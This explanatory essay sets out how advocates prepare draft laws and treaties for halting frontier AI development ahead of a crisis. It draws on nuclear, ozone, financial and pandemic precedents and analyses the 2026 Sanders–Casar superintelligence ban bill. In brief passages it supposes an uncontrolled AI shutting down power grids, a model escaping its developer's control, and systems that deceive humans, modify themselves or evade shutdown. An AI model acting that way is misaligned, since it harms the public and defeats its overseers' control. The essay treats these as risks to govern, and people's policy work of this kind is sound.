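# Preparing an AI halt before a crisis: draft laws, treaties and verification for a post-incident policy window

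## What preparing for a policy window means

Preparing for a policy window means writing the laws, treaties and inspection methods for a halt to the most advanced AI development before a disaster makes governments want one. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, making a large policy change possible. Supporters of this preparation expect the will to act after an AI disaster to last weeks or months, which is less time than a legislature usually needs for a complicated statute and far less than diplomats need for a treaty.

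A post in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, opens with an imagined case in which an AI system that nobody controls shuts down electrical grids in several countries for a week before engineers contain it. Suppose this happened and voters demanded a law to prevent it from happening again. A legislator who wanted to stop companies from training a more powerful successor would have to decide which systems the halt covers, how long it lasts, who inspects the data centres and what happens to a company that ignores it. If nobody had worked out the answers beforehand, committee staff would have to draft the law from scratch while industry lawyers proposed amendments and news coverage moved on to other stories. The legislature might pass only a reporting requirement, or nothing.

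American law was roughly in this position in April 2026, according to a university student who interviewed AI safety researchers for a column in The Progressive, a political magazine. The closest measures the student found were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which provide for annual safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and penalties. Companies in California have fifteen days to report a catastrophe, but the student knew of no public body with the power to act on the report. The column is an opinion piece, not a survey of pending bills, but its remedy, "prepared legislation on the shelf", describes the strategy well.

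A prepared draft is the text of a law or agreement written before a crisis and kept ready for use. Many supporters want drafts for a halt, or moratorium, which is a legally enforced stop to developing AI above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed or open-ended time. A law that forbids everyone to train the next generation of models would be a halt. Pacing is a milder measure that slows frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day, through delays and conditions without stopping it. For example, a company might hold back a model for three months of safety tests.

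Any such text has to define what it forbids. Capability is an awkward threshold because nobody can measure it until the model exists. Drafters can instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. They write it as a power of ten, so 10^25 operations is a one followed by 25 zeros.

Supporters are preparing for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to show that worse is possible, but one that people survive and can respond to. The Option Space post uses the term more broadly, for anything that makes extreme risks vivid, arguably including the release of ChatGPT. The narrower sense suits a halt better, because stopping an industry is much harder for legislators than taking an interest in it.

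### Three streams and the people who join them

The term "policy window" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace his model to an older view of organisations as "organized anarchies", in which people come and go, have little time and do not quite know what they want. Kingdon described three more or less independent streams of activity in such a system. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest group campaigns and changes of government.

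Occasionally a policy window opens and someone can join the three streams, a step that Kingdon's followers call coupling. The people who do this, called policy entrepreneurs, spend time, energy and money promoting a change and persuade officials that their solution fits the current problem. Specialists have often had their solution for years before an event gives them a problem to attach it to, whereas people usually picture experts looking for an answer after a problem appears.

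A proposal also has to meet several criteria to be adopted. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) list technical feasibility, compatibility with prevailing values, the money and political capital required, public acceptance, and the absence of major loopholes. A halt law that nobody outside its drafting group has criticised is unlikely to meet them in the week after a disaster. Perry and Uuk also stress that officials can have more information and still not know what kind of problem they face. In an example they take from Zahariadis, knowing how AIDS spreads does not settle whether it is a medical, educational, political or moral issue. Officials could likewise treat the grid failure as a lapse in cybersecurity, as negligence by one company, or as evidence that nobody should be training such systems. Only the last interpretation leads to a halt, so advocates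 need to have the argument for it ready beforehand.

Policy windows close easily. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes Kingdon's account of why they usually do: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes or a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. Perry and Uuk cite health reform, a priority of Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign, as a case where the window closed when his administration failed to pass the bill.

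The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point two years before Kingdon's book. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the basic job of people like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible. Friedman wanted less government, while a halt to AI development would greatly expand it, so the method can serve opposite causes. The journalist Naomi Klein attacked free-market reformers for exploiting crises in this way, and advocates of a halt are open to the same charge.

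Kingdon's model gives a good reason to have a proposal ready, but it does not estimate how likely a policy window is to open, or how likely a measure as drastic as a halt would be to pass if one did. DeLeo and his co-authors count 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the model, though they also report a long-standing complaint that scholars define its terms differently. Kingdon designed it to explain how issues reach the agenda, and others later extended it to how laws are passed and carried out. *Looking through a policy window*, an academic study of US AI policy, points out that the model has seldom been applied to technology policy.

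### Competitive lock-in and rule lock-in

"Lock-in" refers to two different problems. Competitive lock-in occurs when rivalry between companies or countries makes it infeasible for any of them to stop frontier development, so no restriction can pass. Rule lock-in occurs when a badly designed rule outlasts the emergency that produced it because nobody can get rid of it. The two need separate names because using a crisis to escape competitive lock-in may lead to rule lock-in.

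*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the rivalry as of March 2026. In their account, the United States had no incentive to accept international limits on its companies because it could regulate them at home if it chose, and it preferred to shield them from regulation. China could not accept inspections that would open model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes to outsiders. Middle powers such as Britain were counting on AI for economic growth. France and Germany had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

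A government can take such a position while believing that the danger is real. If it expects its rivals to carry on, holding back would make it little safer and let them get ahead. The same holds for a company among competitors. Persuading one party at a time does not help much, because each has reason to wait for the rest.

That is why some people put their hopes in a crisis. A disaster might change the calculation for every rival at once, and Wilkinson and colleagues expect crises to speed up decisions and weaken the vetoes that normally block coordination. A few people go further and wish for a crisis. The Option Space post quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit: "I hope this year we get a warning shot." Wilkinson and colleagues say explicitly that crises are not desirable, and the case for preparing does not depend on wanting one.

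### How the idea entered AI policy

Calls to stop AI research came before plans for a policy window. Perry and Uuk mention that in 2000 Joy wanted a complete moratorium on research into artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most fields. Their own 2019 essay was the first step towards the present strategy. They observed that researchers had proposed many policies for AI risk but had hardly studied how policies get made. They reasoned that if only states can solve some of the problems, the solutions can pass only when windows open, so anyone working on AI risk should ask how many windows there will be. They raised the possibility of using a catalogue of past AI failures to draw attention to the risk, but wondered whether this might backfire through premature stigma or ineffective policies. The essay mostly raised questions and contained no draft law or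 treaty.

A policy window of sorts opened in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months. The Option Space post credits the release with prompting open letters from thousands of researchers, amendments to the EU AI Act and new AI safety institutes in several countries. No binding international agreement followed, and the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park ended in declarations. Almost two years after the window opened, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that it had been too small for policy organisations' ambitions. That conclusion leaves open whether better-prepared texts might have achieved more or the window was too small for any proposals that ambitious.

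*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) distinguishes halting AI development from having the capacity to halt it. Barnett and Scher wrote it as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000 that turned from technical research towards policy and communications in 2023. They argue that companies are on course to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, without knowing how to control it, and that the likely result is human extinction. They want a worldwide moratorium that might last decades, but concede that the consensus and political will for one do not exist. Their main request is therefore that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

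Barnett and Scher call that option an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand. Building it, they say, commits nobody to using it and requires no agreement about extinction. A government that thinks their fears absurd could want the same monitoring and enforcement against terrorists or the theft of dangerous models. The weak point in this appeal to sceptics, which they acknowledge, is that the capacity to shut down AI projects could serve authoritarian ends. They trust careful design and multilateral enforcement to limit the danger. Even so, when they compare four possible futures, they rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low in the one they prefer, but the risk of a lasting authoritarian order as middling.

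Barnett and Scher have a fixed aim, a halt, and wait for the politics to allow it. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House ten months later, start from the expected crisis and leave the aim fairly open. They recommend "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with core obligations that states settle in advance and parts that can be matched to the crisis that actually comes. They also recommend "red lines" agreed beforehand, formal crisis roles for AI safety institutes, shutdown protocols and private channels between governments. They argue that states can draft such texts in calm conditions because the hardest questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, can wait until approval. A sceptic might answer that a halt would fail on those same questions, even in a crisis.

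### The argument for preparing

Put together from these sources, the case runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI may become dangerous enough that governments will want to stop its development, and they should be able to do so if they decide to.
2. In ordinary times competitive lock-in prevents a halt.
3. A warning shot could loosen the lock-in by making the danger plain to all the rivals at once.
4. The loosening would last weeks or months, which is too short to write a sound law, negotiate a treaty and build the means of checking compliance from nothing.
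5. Governments under pressure reach for proposals that already exist.
6. Writing a draft in advance costs little and obliges nobody to use it.
7. So people who want the option of a halt should prepare for it before the crisis.

Much depends on whether a shock would loosen the rivalry, since otherwise even the best draft would go unused. The ChatGPT episode is weak evidence that it would, because attention rose almost everywhere but governments made no binding international commitments. The claim about cost is sound for drafting documents but doubtful for the rest of the work. Barnett and Scher think that building an Off Switch would probably take months or more even after world leaders and AI companies had decided to do it, so the slowest part of the preparation is also the part that needs government money and consent before any crisis. One objection to early drafting is the view of Guihot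 and colleagues, reported by Perry and Uuk, that attempts to future-proof laws tend to fail and that pre-emptive bans tend to damage a field in the long run.

Even if all the premises hold, measures passed in haste could become lasting bad rules. A usable window might also never open, because AI harms are hard to trace to a cause, rivals blame each other, or incidents like those of 2026 never build enough demand for a halt.

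People who oppose a halt prepare for crises too. A company that wants to keep training models still needs a way to shut one down, and a government trying to win the race still needs to know whom to call when a system fails. Most of the Chatham House recommendations would suit both. Barnett and Scher consider rapid measures against a rogue system or project insufficient by themselves, but observe that many parties already support them. Opponents also have their own proposals ready. One is a national project in which the US government races to build advanced AI ahead of its rivals, a plan that Barnett and Scher call reckless. Another is the Trump administration's framework of March 2026, which asks Congress to override state AI safety laws. A disaster that its victims blame on a foreign system could help the national project more than the halt. Perry and Uuk saw this possibility in 2019. They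 described AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as a "Sputnik moment", felt especially in China, and warned that the wrong framing of such events could feed an arms race.

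## How past crises turned ready-made proposals into rules

Supporters of preparation say that governments under pressure adopt proposals that already exist. A common example is the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, where a nuclear reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, 94 governments meeting in Vienna adopted two binding treaties by consensus. One requires countries to warn others of a nuclear accident whose fallout may reach them, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help. This speed is evidence for preparation only if the negotiators relied on work done before the explosion.

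### Chernobyl and the guidelines that preceded it

Much of that work took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that oversees civilian nuclear cooperation. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* dates the agency's first plan for helping countries after a radiation accident to 1959. In the mid-1960s its members tried to write a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance but gave up because they considered it unattainable, according to IAEA lawyers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In 1967 the IAEA then circulated model agreements for countries to conclude with their neighbours.

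Interest revived after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that governments prepare a convention. IAEA members accepted that a binding agreement would be useful but expected long negotiations, so they decided to write advisory guidelines first, which a treaty conference might use later. Experts drafted guidelines on emergency assistance in 1983 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1984. Advocates of an AI halt now recommend a similar strategy, although the experts also meant countries to use the guidelines straight away.

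The guidelines made little difference on their own. Soviet experts had helped write the reporting guidelines, yet the Soviet Union waited nearly three days to disclose the accident. When a reporter asked what the new treaty would have changed, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

On 21 May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's governing board decided to convene experts to draft conventions on notification and assistance. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The notification convention took effect on 27 October, a month after its adoption, because the drafters had required the consent of only three states, followed by a 30-day wait.

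According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), the earlier guidelines "served as the basis" for the notification treaty. The wording of the two texts supports this. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), a country should report an accident if radioactive material might cross or had crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification treaty sets nearly the same test and keeps that phrase. The guidelines also list the facts to pass on, including the nature and time of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast its spread, and any protective measures. Article 5 repeats the list almost item by item and adds a few other facts, such as the assumed cause. The preamble to the assistance convention refers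 to the agency's earlier guidelines on assistance, and the IAEA's negotiating record reprints both sets of guidelines with the working drafts.

The negotiators also changed the guidelines considerably. The convention binds every party and provides for the settlement of disputes, whereas the guidelines were suggestions for neighbouring countries. But the convention lacks the guidelines' practical trigger, under which a country was to notify its neighbour once a plant had alerted off-site authorities and the emergency planning zone reached across the border. Each government must instead judge for itself whether a release could matter to another country. The Netherlands asked states to report every accident that led to an off-site emergency response, but the conference put off this and similar proposals. The duty to notify also excluded accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear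 powers pledged to disclose those likely to affect a neighbour. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

The guidelines supplied the central definition and most of the reporting duties, and they probably saved weeks of argument. It is less clear whether the treaties needed them. Both conventions are short, required little of governments and restrict nobody's reactors, and many delegates in Vienna valued them as a way to restore public confidence in nuclear power. Governments took much longer to agree on rules for the safety of the plants themselves, adopting the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, eight years after the accident. A treaty to halt AI development would require far more of governments than either 1986 convention did, so the five-month figure is a poor guide to how long one would take.

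Wilkinson and colleagues claim that Cold War tensions had blocked the conventions before Chernobyl. The agency's own lawyers instead cite how long the negotiations were expected to take, and the Soviet role in drafting the guidelines suggests that East and West could already agree on the substance. The accident made both sides more willing to make it binding.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own rules

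Three Mile Island itself led to no treaty. Hardly any radiation escaped, although around 140,000 people left their homes, and the United States could correct the failures the accident exposed by itself. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that the accident turned federal legislation and regulation towards stricter safety standards between 1979 and 1985.

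Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects its members' plants and compares their performance, so that badly run plants face pressure from other operators as well as from the government. Few people outside the United States had a reason to copy it until Chernobyl showed that one operator's accident could damage the whole industry. It then became a model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which was founded on 15 May 1989, according to its *Our history*. WANO sent its first international review team to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992.

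People created both the guidelines and the operators' institute after a smaller accident, and others took them up after a larger one. Advocates of preparing for a halt can reasonably be encouraged by this, because an AI incident that brings no new law might still lead to inspection methods, reporting formats and people who know how to use them. In the nuclear case, however, the larger accident came seven years after the first, and nobody in 1979 knew that it would happen.

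### The ozone hole and the Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a closer parallel to a halt, because governments agreed to cut production of a profitable product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The industry fought regulation for about a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, and a little over two years later governments adopted the protocol.

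By 1985, the UN Environment Programme had been sponsoring talks for years. In March, two months before the British report, governments adopted a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs but let them add some later. According to the newsletter post that imagined a week-long grid failure, the chemical company DuPont also helped, having developed profitable alternatives and dropped its opposition. The protocol's design helped too, because countries could begin with modest cuts and tighten them later, and trade sanctions discouraged them from staying outside.

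This case supports preparing before a crisis, but the diplomatic forum and replacement products were as much a part of that preparation as the treaty text. During a halt, an AI company could keep selling its existing models, but it has nothing comparable to sell in place of the next, more capable one. If DuPont's change of mind was essential, a ready treaty alone would not have been enough.

In 2016 governments met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. This is Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of an off-the-shelf agreement, because a complete US-led draft existed years before its adoption was politically possible. They say the result was faster agreement on protecting the ozone layer, though the main reason to limit HFCs is that they are powerful greenhouse gases.

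The Kigali Amendment shows that a draft text can survive a wait of several years, but no disaster preceded it, so it cannot show that officials use old drafts in an emergency. During the wait, governments also held informal meetings alongside the official negotiations, where they could explore positions without committing themselves. The draft amended a treaty that already had a working system for adopting and enforcing changes, and AI has no such treaty.

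### Finance, WannaCry and COVID-19

Wilkinson and colleagues draw most of their lessons from three other crises, which they chose because the responses differed. They call the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 interventionist. When the American subprime mortgage market collapsed and credit froze around the world, central banks and finance ministries used extraordinary powers to rescue banks. Governments then turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. New banking rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the international Basel III framework, which raised the capital banks must hold.

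In their reading, this worked because the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood the cause, the institutions already existed, and a few authorities could act without waiting for everyone else. One drawback was that richer countries wrote most of the rules and poorer ones had little say. The timing also complicates the case for haste, because Congress passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. A policy window can evidently stay open long enough for legislators to write a complicated law when a crisis keeps hurting people.

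In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web domain. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including the NHS, had not installed it.

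Wilkinson and colleagues call this response networked because companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information through informal contacts. Britain afterwards centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. The attack had little effect on international rules because, they argue, no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They also say the attack clarified which targets states should leave alone, but they note that a UN expert group had developed those norms by 2015. Here too, governments had a text ready, and they reaffirmed it without making it binding.

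Wilkinson and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a cautionary example of an improvised response. Official figures record more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had its International Health Regulations, which its members revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, but governments largely acted on their own. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared an emergency. The United States stayed out, WHO cannot enforce the agreement, and the negotiators left the rules for sharing pathogen samples unfinished. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes about the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, national rivalry over vaccines and WHO's weakness.

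They infer that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting international rules if its cause is undeniable, it harms the major powers equally, and it occurs in a field that already has trusted experts and channels for cooperation. They add that a narrow technical crisis may be easier to handle than a broad one. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because officials who see an incident as a narrow technical problem will probably look for a narrow technical remedy.

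Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ready-made treaty texts for governments to adopt, but they do not describe governments adopting one in any of the three crises. Their evidence better supports preparing institutions with staff, legal powers and expertise, which is harder than preparing a document.

### The five conditions

The newsletter post reaches a similar result by a different route. It compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and asks when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It finds five conditions:

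- An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists and can bring governments together.
- The evidence clearly shows what caused the harm.
- The harm crosses borders, so that several countries have a direct stake.
- Political incentives favour cooperation strongly enough to overcome rivalry.
- Workable technical or legal solutions are available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The IAEA already existed at the time of Three Mile Island, but the harm stayed within the United States. Three governments proposed a convention, which the agency's members put off, writing guidelines first. COVID-19 crossed every border, but its origin remained in dispute and politics divided governments. A draft law or treaty can satisfy only the last condition. Money and years of work can build an institution, and better monitoring may help to establish a cause, but advocates cannot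 control where the harm falls or whether rival governments want to cooperate.

The post offers the conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model, and admits that they overlap. They are also hard to prove wrong. WHO had members, experts and binding regulations in 2020, and the post counts it as a relevant institution that was not enough by itself, while Wilkinson and colleagues list COVID-19 as a crisis with no institutional foundation to build on. If observers call an institution strong only after it has delivered a treaty, the institutional condition explains nothing. To be useful, it would have to specify in advance what makes an institution strong.

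### Prepared or well placed, and still no binding rule

Fukushima is a natural test because it resembles Chernobyl in so many ways. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled a Japanese nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The accident received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale. Its cause was clear, and the IAEA was better equipped than in 1986, with the notification, assistance and safety conventions in force. Yet IAEA members adopted only a non-binding Action Plan. Some governments acted at home, most drastically Germany, which ordered a moratorium on its oldest reactors within days.

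The five conditions suggest one explanation, which is that much less fallout reached other countries in 2011 than in 1986. Another possible explanation is that the easy agreements were already in place. At the time of Chernobyl, no general treaty obliged a government to warn others, and the guidelines showed how to fill that gap. By 2011 the remaining proposals concerned how countries build and upgrade their plants, which affects their spending and sovereignty. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment of this kind to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties adopted a declaration of principles instead. A halt agreement would have more in common with the Swiss proposal than with the conventions of 1986.

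The second test is domestic. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Public anger was intense, and polls found that around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all gun buyers. Two senators, the Democrat Joe Manchin and the Republican Pat Toomey, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. They agreed on their compromise text only in April 2013, but the policy was older. In 1999, after the shooting at Columbine High School, the Senate had narrowly passed a measure on background checks at gun shows, which never became law. The federal checking system had also been running since 1998.

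On 17 April 2013 the amendment won 54 votes to 46 but failed because it needed 60. Four months of attention, a familiar proposal and overwhelming support in the polls were not enough to overcome a determined minority that could block it. The amendment also fitted the event badly. The gunman had used weapons that his mother had bought legally, so opponents could say that it would not have stopped him. Advocates of an AI halt could meet the same objection. If a model already on sale causes a disaster, it will not be obvious that a ban on training larger models would have prevented it, and advocates will have to explain the connection before the vote.

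### What the successes cannot show

Well-known cases make preparation look more effective than it may be, because people remember the drafts that became law. Nobody keeps a list of the model treaties that ministries filed and forgot. The IAEA's history records a few, including the assistance agreement that its members abandoned in the 1960s, but mainly because Chernobyl later made the subject important. The newsletter post uses cases selected partly because they were well documented and often came up in discussions of AI governance. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted variety among responses and say that they did not attempt a comprehensive audit of crises.

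Studying only the crises that led to new rules can make drafts seem more important than they were. Suppose that specialists have a draft ready for 90 of every 100 shocks, and that one shock in ten leads to a new rule whether or not a draft exists. Nine of the ten new rules would then have a draft behind them. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that drafting is nearly essential, although in this example it made no difference. The figures are invented, but it is plausible that drafts are common. In the nuclear field, some relevant plan, model or guideline has existed since 1959.

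To test whether preparation helps, a researcher would have to compare how often rules follow shocks when a draft is ready and when none is. Even that comparison could mislead, because people tend to finish drafts on subjects where agreement is already close. Experts from 19 countries on both sides of the Cold War could write the reporting guidelines in 1984 partly because the subject was uncontroversial. That may also be why a conference could turn the guidelines into a treaty two years later, in which case the draft was more a sign of agreement than a cause of it.

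The three big reactor accidents can be compared within one field, though the sample is very small. The IAEA and some kind of text on accident cooperation existed before each accident, but only Chernobyl quickly led to treaties. Chernobyl differed in that its fallout reached other countries and there was an obvious legal gap that governments could easily close. The wording of the notification treaty shows that the earlier guidelines helped determine its contents, but there is much less reason to think they determined whether there would be a treaty.

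## What a domestic halt law has to contain

A halt law passed in a hurry will probably keep the mistakes in its draft, much as the treaties adopted after Chernobyl kept the wording of the earlier guidelines. The draft has to specify which systems the law covers, what starts and ends the halt, who administers it, what companies may still do and how the state punishes violations.

The main American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department was ready to regulate it.

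### What the bill covers

The pause depends on training compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its developer used at least 10^25 operations to train it, and the secretary heading the new department would adjust the figure every year. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres since 2023, perform about that many operations in a month at a third of their peak speed. The EU AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models presumed to carry systemic risk. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would therefore cover many models already on sale as well as the next generation.

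An earlier US Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a government evaluation programme but would not stop them from training while the programme was being prepared. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, Congress would have to approve any other definition the Secretary of Energy wanted to use.

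Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, but this one also has gaps from the start. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. It can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem. Neither method necessarily takes a new model over the threshold. A drafter could partly close the first gap by also counting the compute used to train the large model, though that might classify any small model trained on chatbot output as an advanced system.

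The superintelligence ban defines its scope by capability instead. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, used "superintelligence" for systems that equal or outperform people in many kinds of mental work, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill's introduction three weeks later, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only equals people at many tasks would fit the first wording but not the second.

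The narrower version still leaves open which humans are the standard. If it means the average adult, a prosecutor could argue that some chatbots already qualify, because they outscore most people on exams in many subjects. If it means the best specialist in each field, a system could become very dangerous before the ban applied to it. The bill could name a set of tests, but developers would then train their models with those tests in mind. It could also leave the judgement to the department and its advisers, but then the scope of a criminal law would depend on who was in office.

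The definition's second branch covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This branch does not require general intelligence, so it could cover a specialised system for designing viruses. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can demonstrate the capability directly without a catastrophe. Officials would have to infer it from weaker evidence.

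The sponsors try to catch such systems earlier. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar also mentioned the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. Evaluators can test a finished model for these abilities, which is more practical than comparing it with human intelligence.

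Characteristics such as deception, self-modification and help with weapons could also cover many systems that nobody considers dangerous. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and sometimes misled its opponents, as good players do. A coding assistant that edits the software it runs on is arguably modifying its own functions. For weapons, the law needs a baseline, because a textbook also helps a would-be weapon maker to some degree. Each characteristic therefore needs a severity threshold, which drafters could work out now.

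### What starts the halt and who administers it

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start when the bill became law, without requiring an incident, test result or official finding first. Congress would therefore need to want a halt when it voted. A standby law would instead authorise an official to order a pause after a trigger, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Legislators might find a standby law easier to pass when there is no crisis. The Sanders–Casar bill suits a different plan, in which supporters keep it ready and bring it to a vote after a warning shot.

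If the pause starts at enactment, companies have an incentive to release models early. The pause forbids deploying unreleased systems, so a company that saw the bill gaining votes would want to release its newest model before the president signed it, perhaps with less testing than planned. The bill could remove that incentive by applying the deployment ban to every covered model released after the bill was introduced.

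A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, would administer both measures. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and obtain final approval before releasing them. The department could also inspect powerful models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. Destroying a superintelligence would be useful only if inspectors found it early and knew where every copy was.

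Companies would have to obey the pause from the first day, but the department's inspectors would arrive months later. Until then federal prosecutors could bring cases, but they have few people who could tell whether a data centre was training a model or answering customers' questions. S. 2938 reduces this problem by giving its evaluation programme to the Department of Energy, which already runs national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. The Secretary would have 90 days to set the programme up. A halt law could likewise name an existing agency to enforce the pause until the new department was ready.

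### What companies could still do

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Companies could keep training models below the threshold. They could apparently also keep selling larger models they had already released, since The Standard describes the deployment ban as applying to unreleased ones.

However, during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, and companies also use it to correct faults. Suppose users found a way to make a released model give instructions for producing a pathogen. The company could withdraw the model or put a filter in front of it, but could not retrain it to refuse. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, the pause would prevent some work that makes existing systems safer. The exception would have to be narrow, because a developer could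 describe almost any improvement as a safety measure.

The rule would also affect people outside the large companies. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone with enough hardware can download and adapt it. A university group that fine-tuned it to summarise medical records would violate the pause, while a company with a stronger but more efficiently trained model might not.

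The definition of "deploy" matters even more. A company could keep a model off the market while its own engineers use it to write code and plan experiments. If the law counts only public release as deployment, the most capable models could keep speeding up research inside companies throughout the halt. A careful draft would say whether internal use counts.

### Penalties

Executives and outsiders who recklessly violated certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The Standard reports that other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves a company,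 cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

Recklessness usually means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it without justification. It is a sensible standard for superintelligence because developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. If prosecutors had to prove intent, almost any defendant could claim that the result was a surprise, while a law that required no proof of fault could send an engineer to prison for a result they truly did not expect. Proof of recklessness would depend heavily on what the company had written down before training, which is a good reason to require risk assessments at that stage.

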